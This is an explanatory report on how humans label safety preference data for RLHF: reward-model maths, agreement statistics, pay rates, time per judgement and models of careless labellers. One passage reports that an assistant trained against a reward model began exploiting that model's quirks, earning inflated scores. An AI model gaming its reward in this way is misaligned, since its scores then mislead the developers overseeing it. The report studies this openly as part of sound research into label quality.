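# Pay, Expertise and Time per Judgement in Human Labelling of Safety Preference Data

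## How preference labelling works and how its quality is measured

In preference labelling, a person compares two responses from a language model and marks the better one. Developers of chat assistants train their models on these judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labellers range from crowdworkers, who sign up on an online platform and need no special knowledge, to experts such as psychiatrists and lawyers. Some are paid a fixed sum per judgement and others by the hour. How much pay, expertise and time affect the quality of the labels depends on what counts as a good label.

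### How developers collect preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and a labeller picks the better response by a stated criterion. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an easy example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Real pairs are often much closer in quality. Much of the method's appeal is that labellers do not have to write a good answer themselves. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

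*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and widely used collection of preference data built by Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose between two responses, after which the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four pairs, and the first batch held 44,000 pairs for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. The researchers discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight in training.

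Other collectors use different formats. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors declare a tie. Some products record only a thumbs up or down, and some labellers rate a single response from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on the comparisons and keeps the ratings as supplementary data. The appropriate statistics also depend on the format, since a measure designed for A-or-B choices does not suit a five-point rating.

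### How a reward model learns from the pairs

No developer can ask a person to judge every response that a model produces during training. A reward model does the job instead. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

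P(a labeller prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. It gives 50% for no gap, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Human judgements may not follow this curve. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labels. For each pair, the model gives a probability, P, for the choice the labeller made, and training changes the model to reduce the loss, −log P. Suppose the model already scores A above B by 2. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment to the scores is about seven times as strong. The loss is the same whether the choice was a careless slip or a considered minority view. Over many similar pairs,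 the adjustments balance when the gap between the scores matches the split among labellers, so a split of 73 to 27 produces a gap of about 1 and an even split produces none.

The reward model then steers the assistant. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

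Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved since training began, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those that people labelled. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the assistant was exploiting the training model's quirks. Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use reward model scores. It generates a batch of responses (16 in most of Anthropic's collection) and keeps the one with the highest score.

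### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. The exact wording varies between datasets. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues hardly defined either term. They let crowdworkers interpret both as they saw fit, apart from telling them that lying is not helpful. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice known as red teaming, and to pick the more harmful of two responses. Training should then favour the response the worker did not pick.

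Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Suppose a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, and one response gives a workable plan while the other declines. A labeller judging helpfulness should pick the plan and one judging harmlessness should pick the refusal, so they disagree even though both have done the job properly. The criteria also conflict when a cautious response avoids every risk but gives no help to a user with an innocent request. The conflict was strong in Anthropic's data, where reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, although models trained on a mixture learned to handle both. Agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the labellers used.

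### What counts as a good label

People who call a set of labels "high quality" may mean that labellers agree with one another, that they agree with a reference label, or that the labels are useful for training. A reference label is an answer that someone has decided to treat as correct, such as an expert's verdict or the known answer to a gold question. Gold questions are items that a project mixes in with the others to check a labeller's care or skill.

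Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), a handbook chapter on labelling language data, treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers, whom the researchers had not expected to check facts, often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, and two workers who made the same mistake would have agreed with each other.

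Reference labels have a weakness in this field because they are usually another person's opinion. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, which measures the crowdworkers' accuracy only if the reader takes the researchers as the standard. A reader who doesn't will see a difference in taste between the two groups.

Developers pay for labels mainly because they are useful for training, but this usefulness is the most expensive quality to measure, since someone has to train a model on the labels and then test it. A common shortcut is to check how often a reward model picks the response that labellers preferred in pairs held back from training. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a reward model that predicts choices well may still be a poor guide for the assistant. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), however, reports that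 reward models that did better on a cleaned copy of *HH-RLHF*, the public version of Anthropic's pairs, also produced better-aligned assistants. Labels can also be useful without being individually reliable. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers. Averaging over many labels probably cancelled some of their individual errors.

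### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to grasp and easy to misread, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that part. Their general form is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two labellers, calculates the expected agreement from how often each labeller uses each label.

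If two labellers each choose the first response in half of the preference pairs, guessing would make them agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 50%, of pairs. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26, and raw agreement of 73% gives 0.46. A ten-point difference in raw agreement becomes a difference of 0.20 in kappa because kappa measures agreement above chance as a share of the 50 points available. According to Artstein, computational linguists mostly use 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels, though somewhat lower values are acceptable in some circumstances. Both kappas are well below 0.8, but that threshold developed around tasks where written guidelines are supposed to fix one correct answer, and a choice between two decent responses may not have one.

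Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen differed 40% of the time, so alpha is only 0.095. For two labellers and a large set of A-or-B choices, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha is more useful for messier data because it allows any number of labellers, can handle items that some of them skipped, and can penalise near misses less than wide ones. The choice of penalty can change the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and a five-value scale, alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts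 the same and 0.849 if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. An alpha for graded preferences is therefore hard to interpret if the penalty rule isn't reported.

For numerical ratings the standard measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the items and not from the raters:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

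If real differences between responses contribute a variance of 3 and the raters contribute 1, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.75. There are several versions of the ICC, and they can give different values. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, a "consistency" ICC ignores the difference and stays at 1, while an "absolute agreement" ICC falls. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different versions side by side, because a consistency value above the absolute agreement value reveals a systematic bias between raters. As a rough guide, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a scale by Koo and Li that rates an ICC below 0.5 as poor, up to 0.75 as moderate, up to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. The scale comes from clinical measurement, such as assessments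 of arm movement, and preference data have no equivalent convention.

### When the statistics mislead

Both raw agreement and kappa have problems when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein describes a search for mentions of gene renaming in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 qualify. If two labellers each marked 200, with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Their kappa would be just below zero, meaning that they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

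The opposite happened in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations. Each of its pairs consists of two situations that share one request, rather than two responses to a prompt, but agreement is calculated the same way. Two people checked whether 200 of these pairs were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5%. Kappa was 0 because it measures agreement beyond chance, and when one person accepts everything and the other accepts 99.5%, chance alone predicts 99.5% agreement. When the same two people did a different check on 400 situations, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985 because both answers came up often.

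Two careful labellers can therefore have a kappa of 0 if the data contain too few examples of the rarer label to show whether they could recognise it. Choices between a first and a second response are usually balanced enough to avoid this problem, but it can affect "safe" and "unsafe" labels on responses from a well-behaved model, because few of those responses are unsafe. Researchers should check the underlying counts before blaming the labellers for a low kappa on such labels. Statisticians have also proposed other estimates of chance agreement, including one by Gwet that has become more popular as criticism of Cohen's has grown, according to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*.

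A single coefficient can also hide low agreement on part of the data. Artstein and his collaborators had four people rate how coherent a computer character's replies were, and found a respectable overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097, close to guessing, for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell the two kinds of reply apart, which raised the overall figure, but they could not tell one evasive reply from another. The same can happen in a preference dataset that mixes obvious pairs with borderline ones.

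### Piece rates, hourly pay and qualifications

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each judgement, whatever time it takes. To compare it with a wage, one needs the number of judgements expected in an hour:

implied hourly wage = piece rate × (3,600 / expected seconds per judgement)

If a judgement pays $0.05 and is expected to take 20 seconds, a labeller should complete 180 an hour and earn $9. This figure depends heavily on the time estimate, which normally comes from the employer. A labeller who reads both responses closely and needs 40 seconds earns $4.50 an hour, while one who skims them in 10 seconds earns $18. Piece rates reward speed unless something else in the arrangement penalises carelessness. Workers also earn less per hour when delays make tasks longer. When Anthropic introduced a slower model into its chat window, the crowdworkers pointed out that each task now took longer,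 and Bai and colleagues raised the pay.

About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* from before the closure set out the terms. A client posted a task with a stated reward and a time limit. Once a worker submitted an answer, the client had 30 days to approve it and pay, or to reject it as wrong or careless. Clients could add a bonus for good work. The implied hourly wage leaves out rejected tasks and the time workers spent looking for the next task, so actual earnings could be lower.

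Clients could also restrict a task to workers with a particular qualification. The best known was "Masters", which Amazon awarded automatically to workers who scored highest in a statistical model of their approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. Amazon withdrew it if their performance slipped. The qualification reflected client approval across many kinds of task, but did not show that the holder knew any medicine or law. Anthropic recruited US-based Masters after trying the wider pool of workers and finding the data considerably worse, though it based this judgement on spot-checks, not a systematic comparison.

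Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the employer pays for slow work. Bai and colleagues hired a second group through Upwork, a freelance marketplace where clients can easily pay by the hour. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations there, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. The two groups differed in more than how they were paid, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of hourly pay.

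## What labellers are paid, who they are and how long they get

Published pay for people who judge AI responses ranges from about $5 to $250 an hour. Most of the figures come from a sentence or two in the appendix of a research paper, and few papers state who the labellers were, what they earned and how long each judgement took. Only some of the records concern preference pairs about safety. Others come from related tasks, such as comparing legal documents or checking test questions for AI tutors, for which researchers recruited labellers in similar ways.

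### Five cents for twenty seconds

*Elephant in the Room* gives one of the more complete records. Three postgraduates judged responses for $0.05 each, and the researchers expected a judgement to take 20 seconds on average, which implies $9 an hour. The researchers called the postgraduates "well-educated", meaning they could tell good responses from bad ones and fully understood the scoring criteria. This definition doesn't specify what the three had studied or whether any of them knew much about safety.

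The postgraduates had two tasks. In one, they compared a response from a newly trained assistant with the response that Anthropic's crowdworkers had originally preferred. They chose the less harmful response, or the more helpful one if both were harmless. In the other, they scored single responses for harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and fluency, then reviewed all their scores and signed a statement that they had been consistent. Their labels were used to evaluate models, while the language model GPT-4 relabelled the training data.

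The researchers give one rate and one expected time for all of this, and it is unclear whether the 20 seconds include the final review. If the review added five seconds an item, the implied wage would fall to $7.20 an hour. Twenty seconds is also very little time for the reading, since someone who reads 240 words a minute would get through only 80 words, and many of Anthropic's prompts are conversations with several turns. The postgraduates may have skimmed, or they may have taken longer and earned less than $9 an hour, but the researchers reported no measured times that would show which.

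Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) paid for a similar judgement on some of the same data in *LEGEND*. They asked three people to grade 100 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 100 from Safe-RLHF, another safety dataset. Each pair already had a winner, and the labellers marked whether it was negligibly, slightly or distinctly better. *LEGEND* calls the labellers experts but doesn't name their field. The work took about four hours and cost about $40 per person. If each person spent four hours, a pair took about 72 seconds and earned the labeller $0.20, or $10 an hour.

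The price per pair was therefore four times that in *Elephant in the Room*, but the hourly wage was almost the same because each pair took 3.6 times as long. The time and wage figures depend on how one reads a single sentence, however. If the four hours were the total for all three people, each pair took 24 seconds and the pay was $30 an hour.

The longer time is plausible for these pairs, because close pairs probably take more reading than pairs with an obvious winner. When Feng and colleagues combined the three labellers' votes, half of the Anthropic pairs and 59% of the Safe-RLHF pairs fell into the lowest grade, which meant that the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure.

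### Anthropic's Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers

Anthropic's early data collection offers a rough way to compare piece rates with hourly pay on safety preference data. The company kept a group of around 30 "select" workers for its priority tasks. About half came from Upwork and were paid by the hour, and the other half were Mechanical Turk Masters on piece rates. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, or between four and six times as many per person as the Upwork workers.

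Bai and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the Mechanical Turk workers tended to take on more work and that their pay structure encouraged quicker conversations. The researchers did not publish hours worked, so the size of the piece-rate effect is unknown. If the Mechanical Turk workers put in twice the hours, they also worked two to three times as fast, but if they put in four times the hours, there may have been little difference in speed.

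The jobs also differed slightly, because late in the project Upwork workers could rewrite one of the two responses. Anthropic then recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. Rewriting takes longer than choosing a response, but rewrites affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

Anthropic's way of choosing the select workers makes the comparison harder still. On Mechanical Turk it first picked the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data at that point. It then kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. The researchers did not select workers by how well they chose between responses, though they checked this later. They conjectured that someone who writes well and starts interesting discussions will also judge the answers better. Mechanical Turk workers had to be fast or work long hours to be considered, so that half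 of the group would probably have been more productive than the Upwork half under any pay scheme.

A second, larger group of Masters worked less regularly and mainly did red teaming for the harmlessness data. This less selected group therefore probably contributed a larger share of the harmlessness pairs than of the helpfulness pairs.

Anthropic surveyed both groups. Of the 28 select workers who answered, 71% had a college or postgraduate degree, compared with 64% of the 115 others. People aged 25 to 44 made up 82% of the select respondents and 59% of the others. The published results do not cover professions, so they cannot show whether any of the workers had training in medicine, law or another subject that came up in the conversations.

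Anthropic tried to pay all its labellers significantly more than California's minimum wage. It often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical faults, since workers paid by the task earn nothing while a page fails to load. But its description of the data collection gives no dollar rate or time per comparison, so outsiders can't calculate the implied hourly wage for one of the most widely used preference datasets.

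### Wages set by place and platform

A Peking University project in 2023 is more specific about wages. It used 70 full-time crowdworkers, employed through a labelling company, to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their estimated average wage was between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. The university agreed to pay above the market price so that the company could recruit better-qualified people. All the workers had passed a national college English test. The researchers did not deal with the workers directly, so the wage is their estimate of what the company paid. They did not report how long workers spent on each item.

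Three years later, pay in the same city looked similar for people with more relevant experience. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether AI agents pick tools with more access than a task needs. Two people with experience in AI safety checked its test scenarios for $8.53 to $9.18 an hour, when the minimum wage had risen to $3.79. Their top rate was nine cents above the top rate for the 2023 crowdworkers. The comparison is rough because the task was different and exchange rates had moved, but it doesn't suggest a large premium for safety experience.

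Pay can run against qualifications even within one project. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, researchers hired three groups:

- Six undergraduates from nationally ranked technical universities checked items in mathematics, physics and chemistry for $5 an hour.
- Three doctoral students with at least two years of teaching or tutoring experience judged risks for $15 an hour.
- Twenty-four crowdworkers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, earned $10 an hour after passing a screening test.

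The crowdworkers earned twice as much as the undergraduates, whose job was to apply their knowledge of the subject. This seems to be because of where the researchers recruited. They paid the undergraduates more than the local minimum wage and paid the crowdworkers according to Prolific's fair-pay guidelines. An undergraduate took about two and a half minutes to label a single exchange and six minutes to label a longer conversation, which comes to $0.21 and $0.50 an item. The researchers also paid the doctoral students for time in training sessions, which a wage calculated only from finished items leaves out.

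Some papers describe pay too vaguely for readers to work out the amount. *AfriGuard* (2026) uses 30 native speakers, three per language, to label safety data in African languages, and describes their pay as being in accordance with "international wage standards". *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) paid 31 Prolific workers in the United States "$11/hour above the federal minimum wage" to rate generated text for bias and fluency. This could mean $11 an hour, which is more than the federal minimum of $7.25, or $11 on top of the minimum, which makes $18.25.

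### What experts cost

The highest rate comes from a Meta project, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), which tests how well AI judges can tell a better response from a worse one on 5,211 prompts with images. The researchers recruited experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects, as well as people for general questions, through the labelling company Surge AI, and offered $250 an hour. Three people judged each item. At that rate, an item that took each of them two minutes would cost $25.

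None of this money paid for safety labels, because the 1,008 safety items reused existing answers. About half show a photograph of a person and ask, for example, whether that person is rich or poor, and the accepted answer is "unclear". The others ask whether a meme is hateful, with the answer taken from an older dataset. Much of the experts' work was not preference labelling either. For the knowledge and mathematics items, Yasunaga and colleagues started with a response that had the right final answer and asked the experts whether its reasoning was also sound. The $250 rate therefore reflects the cost of finding people who could check college-level reasoning in dozens of subjects, and is a poor guide to the price of a harmlessness judgement.

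Lawyers provide the best record of how long experts take. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge legal documents written by a language model. In about 242 hours of recorded work, they made 1,530 choices between two documents and gave 1,539 scores against a detailed marking scheme. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a choice and 4.73 minutes for a score. The instructions encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on any one judgement, about ten times the median for a choice.

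The median may be short partly because each lawyer who compared documents saw three versions of the same piece of work and judged all three possible pairs. The first pair required reading two new documents, the second one, and the third none. Labellers of preference data often see an unfamiliar pair every time, so they would probably need longer. Yang and colleagues also suggest that some of the speed may have come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

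These lawyers' earnings are harder to establish, because the researchers' figures are estimates of what the time was worth, not records of payments. Forty of the lawyers came through Snorkel AI, a data company, and 11 through the pro bono programmes of the large law firms where they worked. The researchers valued all the time at $48,500, counting the firms' lawyers at $1,000 an hour and the others at $125. Those rates imply about 21 hours from the firms' lawyers and 221 from Snorkel's. At $125 an hour, the median choice cost about $4, or 80 times the five cents in *Elephant in the Room*.

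*AI Evaluation*, a job advertisement from about 2025 by Mercor, which recruits people to produce and check data for AI laboratories, offers $47 to $90 an hour to people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The job is to judge AI outputs against safety criteria such as bias, misinformation and unsafe reasoning, and to write down the reasons. The bottom of the range is five times the wage in the Beijing project or *Elephant in the Room*.

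The advertisement calls the annotators experts, but it welcomes applicants from non-technical backgrounds and requires no annotation experience. Applicants must be able to make careful, consistent decisions in ambiguous cases. This does not make them experts in the way a psychiatrist is an expert on responses about self-harm. The advertised rate also does not show what annotators earn, because Mercor hires them as independent contractors and can shorten or end a project early. Mercor gives no expected time per item.

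### Where the times come from

Many of the times in these records are forecasts. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), Upwork workers earned $5 for making 40 choices between two systems' summaries of a text's meaning. The researchers estimated that this would take at most 30 minutes and calculated a rate of $10 an hour. If it took 45 minutes, the rate was $6.67 an hour. The workers were experienced, with more than $50,000 in earnings and a verified record of similar work. Because they were paid a fixed amount per batch, hiring on Upwork does not guarantee an hourly wage, so the contrast at Anthropic came from the payment terms as well as the platform.

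*From Variance to Invariance* (2026) reports an effective wage of €18.30 an hour, based on rough estimates of how long labelling would take. Four students each received €912.60 for labelling 592 documents. The researchers expected 488 of the documents to take four minutes each and the other 104 to take ten, or about 50 hours in total. If the shorter documents had taken five minutes, the wage would have been €15.73. The students were analysing documents, not comparing model responses, but the arithmetic is the same for any fixed payment.

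Employers who pay by the hour don't need to forecast how long each item will take. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid people by the hour to look for contradictions between scientific peer reviews, because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty. A pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes on average. The study also limited work to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. Preference pairs vary too, from two one-line refusals to two long answers about medication, and a flat piece rate pays the same for both.

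Researchers can also set a minimum time per item. The study in which Prolific workers rated text for bias and fluency required at least 30 seconds per item, to encourage careful reading. That minimum was 1.5 times the average time expected in *Elephant in the Room*.

Measured times are better evidence, although they depend on what is timed. Islam and Song (2026), in *PlaylistEval*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two answers to questions about long videos. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had the platform's Masters qualification, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. They earned an average of $8.23 an hour. Median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes across workers, and the 87 hours of work produced 456 valid ratings, an average of more than 11 minutes each. To help the workers, the researchers had marked the relevant moments in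 the videos and underlined the differences between the answers.

The lawyers' times are also unreliable because they come from a website's record of when a page opened and closed, which includes any breaks. Yang and colleagues left 56 records of more than 30 minutes out of their total. The longest, at 3,244 minutes (more than two days), is certainly not reading time, but a record of 35 minutes might be. Counting each of the 56 as 30 minutes would have added 28 hours, or about 12%, to the total. Even without them, the average judgement took 4.8 minutes, above the median for both kinds of task, because a minority of judgements took much longer than the rest.

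The table brings together the records that involve AI responses or safety material. A blank means that the source gives no figure.

| Study | Year | Labellers | Qualification | Pay | Time per item | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 15 select Mechanical Turk workers | US-based Masters, chosen for their conversations | Piece rate | | |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 15 select Upwork workers | Light vetting | By the hour | | |
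| Peking University project | 2023 | 70 full-time crowdworkers | College English test and screening | Wage from a labelling company | | $7.02–9.09 (estimated) |
| *Elephant in the Room* | 2024 | 3 postgraduates | "Well-educated" | $0.05 an item | 20 seconds (expected) | $9 (implied) |
| Feng and colleagues | 2024 | 3 people | "Experts", field not named | About $40 for 200 pairs | 72 seconds (measured, if 4 hours each) | $10 (implied) |
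| Yasunaga and colleagues | 2025 | Experts, three per item | Mathematics, 30 academic subjects, general | By the hour | | $250 (stated) |
| *Beyond Fact Retrieval* | 2025 | Upwork workers | Over $50,000 earned, verified experience | $5 for 40 items | 45 seconds at most (expected) | $10 (implied) |
| Mercor | About 2025 | Safety specialists | No annotation experience required | By the hour | | $47–90 (advertised) |
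| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | 51 lawyers | Median of 10 years' experience | Some worked pro bono | 1.92 minutes per choice (measured median) | $125 or $1,000 (assigned value) |
| Islam and Song | 2026 | Mechanical Turk workers | Masters with high approval rates | | 7–11 minutes (measured medians) | $8.23 (stated average) |
| *SafeTutors* | 2026 | 6 undergraduates | Studying at ranked technical universities | By the hour | 2.5 or 6 minutes (reported averages) | $5 (stated) |
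| *SafeTutors* | 2026 | 3 doctoral students | At least 2 years of teaching or tutoring | By the hour | | $15 (stated) |
| *SafeTutors* | 2026 | 24 Prolific workers | Passed screening | | | $10 (from median time) |
| *When Lower Privileges Suffice* | 2026 | 2 people | Experience in AI safety | By the hour | | $8.53–9.18 (stated) |
| *AfriGuard* | 2026 | 30 native speakers | Priority for language and labelling backgrounds | "International wage standards" | | |

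### What Mechanical Turk workers earned

All of these figures come from employers or recruiters. Logs from workers' own browsers give a much lower estimate of what crowdwork paid. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) used a browser extension that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. It recorded when they accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Most tasks on the platform then were jobs such as transcription, data collection and image tagging, and preference labelling for chat assistants came later.

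The simplest way to calculate this wage is to divide the reward by the time between accepting a task and submitting it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once, to stop others taking them, and then did them one by one. Counting the wait as work makes the wage look too low, while ignoring the time between tasks makes it look too high. Hara and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. One merged overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work, and the other also merged tasks less than a minute apart. The median wage per worker was $1.77 by the simple method, $2.11 with overlapping tasks merged and $1.99 with short gaps included.

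Counting the gaps between tasks lowers median hourly pay more when the median is taken across stretches of work instead of across workers. The median stretch paid $3.18 an hour when the researchers merged only overlapping tasks, and $1.77 when they included gaps of up to a minute. Workers spent some of that unpaid time looking for the next task. They also lost income on unfinished tasks, which paid nothing, and on work that clients rejected. Only about 30% of the records showed whether the client had approved the work, so the cost of rejection is less certain.

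The average client paid $11.58 an hour, but workers earned much less on average because low-paying clients posted far more work. Suppose one client offers an hour of work at $20 and another offers 99 hours at $2. The average client pays $11 an hour, but the average hour of work pays $2.18. A survey of research papers would have the same bias, because it gives a small, well-paid project as much weight as a large, badly paid one.

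Workers labelling preference pairs on an open platform would lose pay in the same ways. At the rate in *Elephant in the Room*, a ten-second gap after each pair would cut the implied wage from $9 an hour to $6, and if clients also rejected one pair in ten, it would fall to $5.40. Anthropic's select workers probably lost less, because they regularly received priority tasks and could report problems over a shared chat channel. The workers in the logs had volunteered to track their hourly pay, and half of them recorded fewer than 130 tasks, so they may not represent the full-time workers who did much of the labelling. The logs contained no correct answers for the tasks, so they can't be used to check whether better-paid work was more accurate.

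### Pay, skill and task vary together

Comparing the records by wage would not show whether higher pay improves labels, because the groups differ in too many other ways. The $250 experts were paid 28 times as much as the $9 postgraduates, but almost everything else about the two groups differed too. The experts checked college-level reasoning about images, while the postgraduates compared chat responses for harm and helpfulness. If the experts' labels turned out to be better, the cause could be the money, the experts' knowledge, the existence of a correct answer, or the three opinions on every item.

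Groups within one project are not much easier to compare. The undergraduates, doctoral students and crowdworkers in *SafeTutors* each handled a different stage of the checking. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers did the same work for different rewards, but those who worked pro bono came from large law firms, and the researchers valued their time at eight times the others' rate. A simple comparison might suggest that removing pay improves the labels, when the difference was who took part.

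The bias can also run in the other direction. Employers tend to pay more for difficult work, and people disagree more about difficult items. When Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to review one another's choices, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between responses was harder. A company that paid extra for such conversations would see the lowest agreement on its best-paid labels, even if the extra money had made every labeller more careful. To separate these effects, an employer would have to vary pay while keeping the task and recruitment the same.

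Guessed times also distort comparisons between implied wages and speed, because an error in the time changes both. Suppose two projects each pay $0.10 to label a pair, which takes 40 seconds. One team estimates 40 seconds and reports $9 an hour, while the other estimates 20 seconds and reports $18. The second team's labellers appear to earn twice as much and work twice as fast, although both groups had the same pay and speed.

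## What statistical theory says about careless labels and how to pay for careful ones

Pay, skill and task vary together in real projects, so theorists start with an imaginary labeller. They assume a simple pattern of carelessness, work out how it affects the labels, and ask what kind of pay would make careful work worthwhile.

### A labeller who sometimes guesses

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose a model in which a labeller judges some preference pairs with care and picks at random on the rest. The share judged with care is the commitment rate, η (eta). In the original model, a careful labeller's choice is like that of a careful person drawn at random from the population, and no response has to be correct. The arithmetic is easier with an added assumption that every pair has one right answer, which a careful labeller finds with probability p. A guess is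 right half the time, so the labeller's overall accuracy, q, is

q = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If careful judgements are right 90% of the time and the labeller is careful on 70% of pairs, accuracy is 78%.

Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and make their errors independently,

agreement = q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)²

Two labellers who are always careful, with p = 0.9, agree on 82% of pairs. If both are careful only 70% of the time, they agree on about 66%. Agreement falls by 16 points here, more than the 12-point fall in accuracy.

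The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the two groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75.5% of the time. For labellers with different accuracies q₁ and q₂, agreement is 1/2 + 2(q₁ − 1/2)(q₂ − 1/2). If the researchers were always right, then the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers' accuracy was about 66%.

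Agreement doesn't show why accuracy is low. A labeller with 75.5% accuracy could be right 90% of the time when careful but careful on only 64% of the pairs, or could always be careful and find the pairs hard. Better incentives might help the careless labeller, but the careful one needs more knowledge or clearer instructions.

### What majority votes can and cannot fix

If three labellers each have accuracy q and make independent errors, their majority vote is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). When each labeller is 75.5% accurate, the majority vote is right about 85% of the time with three labellers and about 90% with five.

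Shared errors reduce this gain and make the loss hard to see, because they raise agreement. Suppose that on half of the pairs all three labellers choose the longer response, which is better 75.5% of the time. On the other half they judge independently, with the same accuracy. Each labeller is still right 75.5% of the time, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Agreement between any two of them rises from 63% to about 82%. Anyone who put 82% into the formula for independent labellers would conclude that each was about 90% accurate.

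A majority vote can also reduce accuracy on particular pairs. If a false claim stated confidently fools most people, so that each labeller has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three has a 35% chance, and a larger panel has an even lower one.

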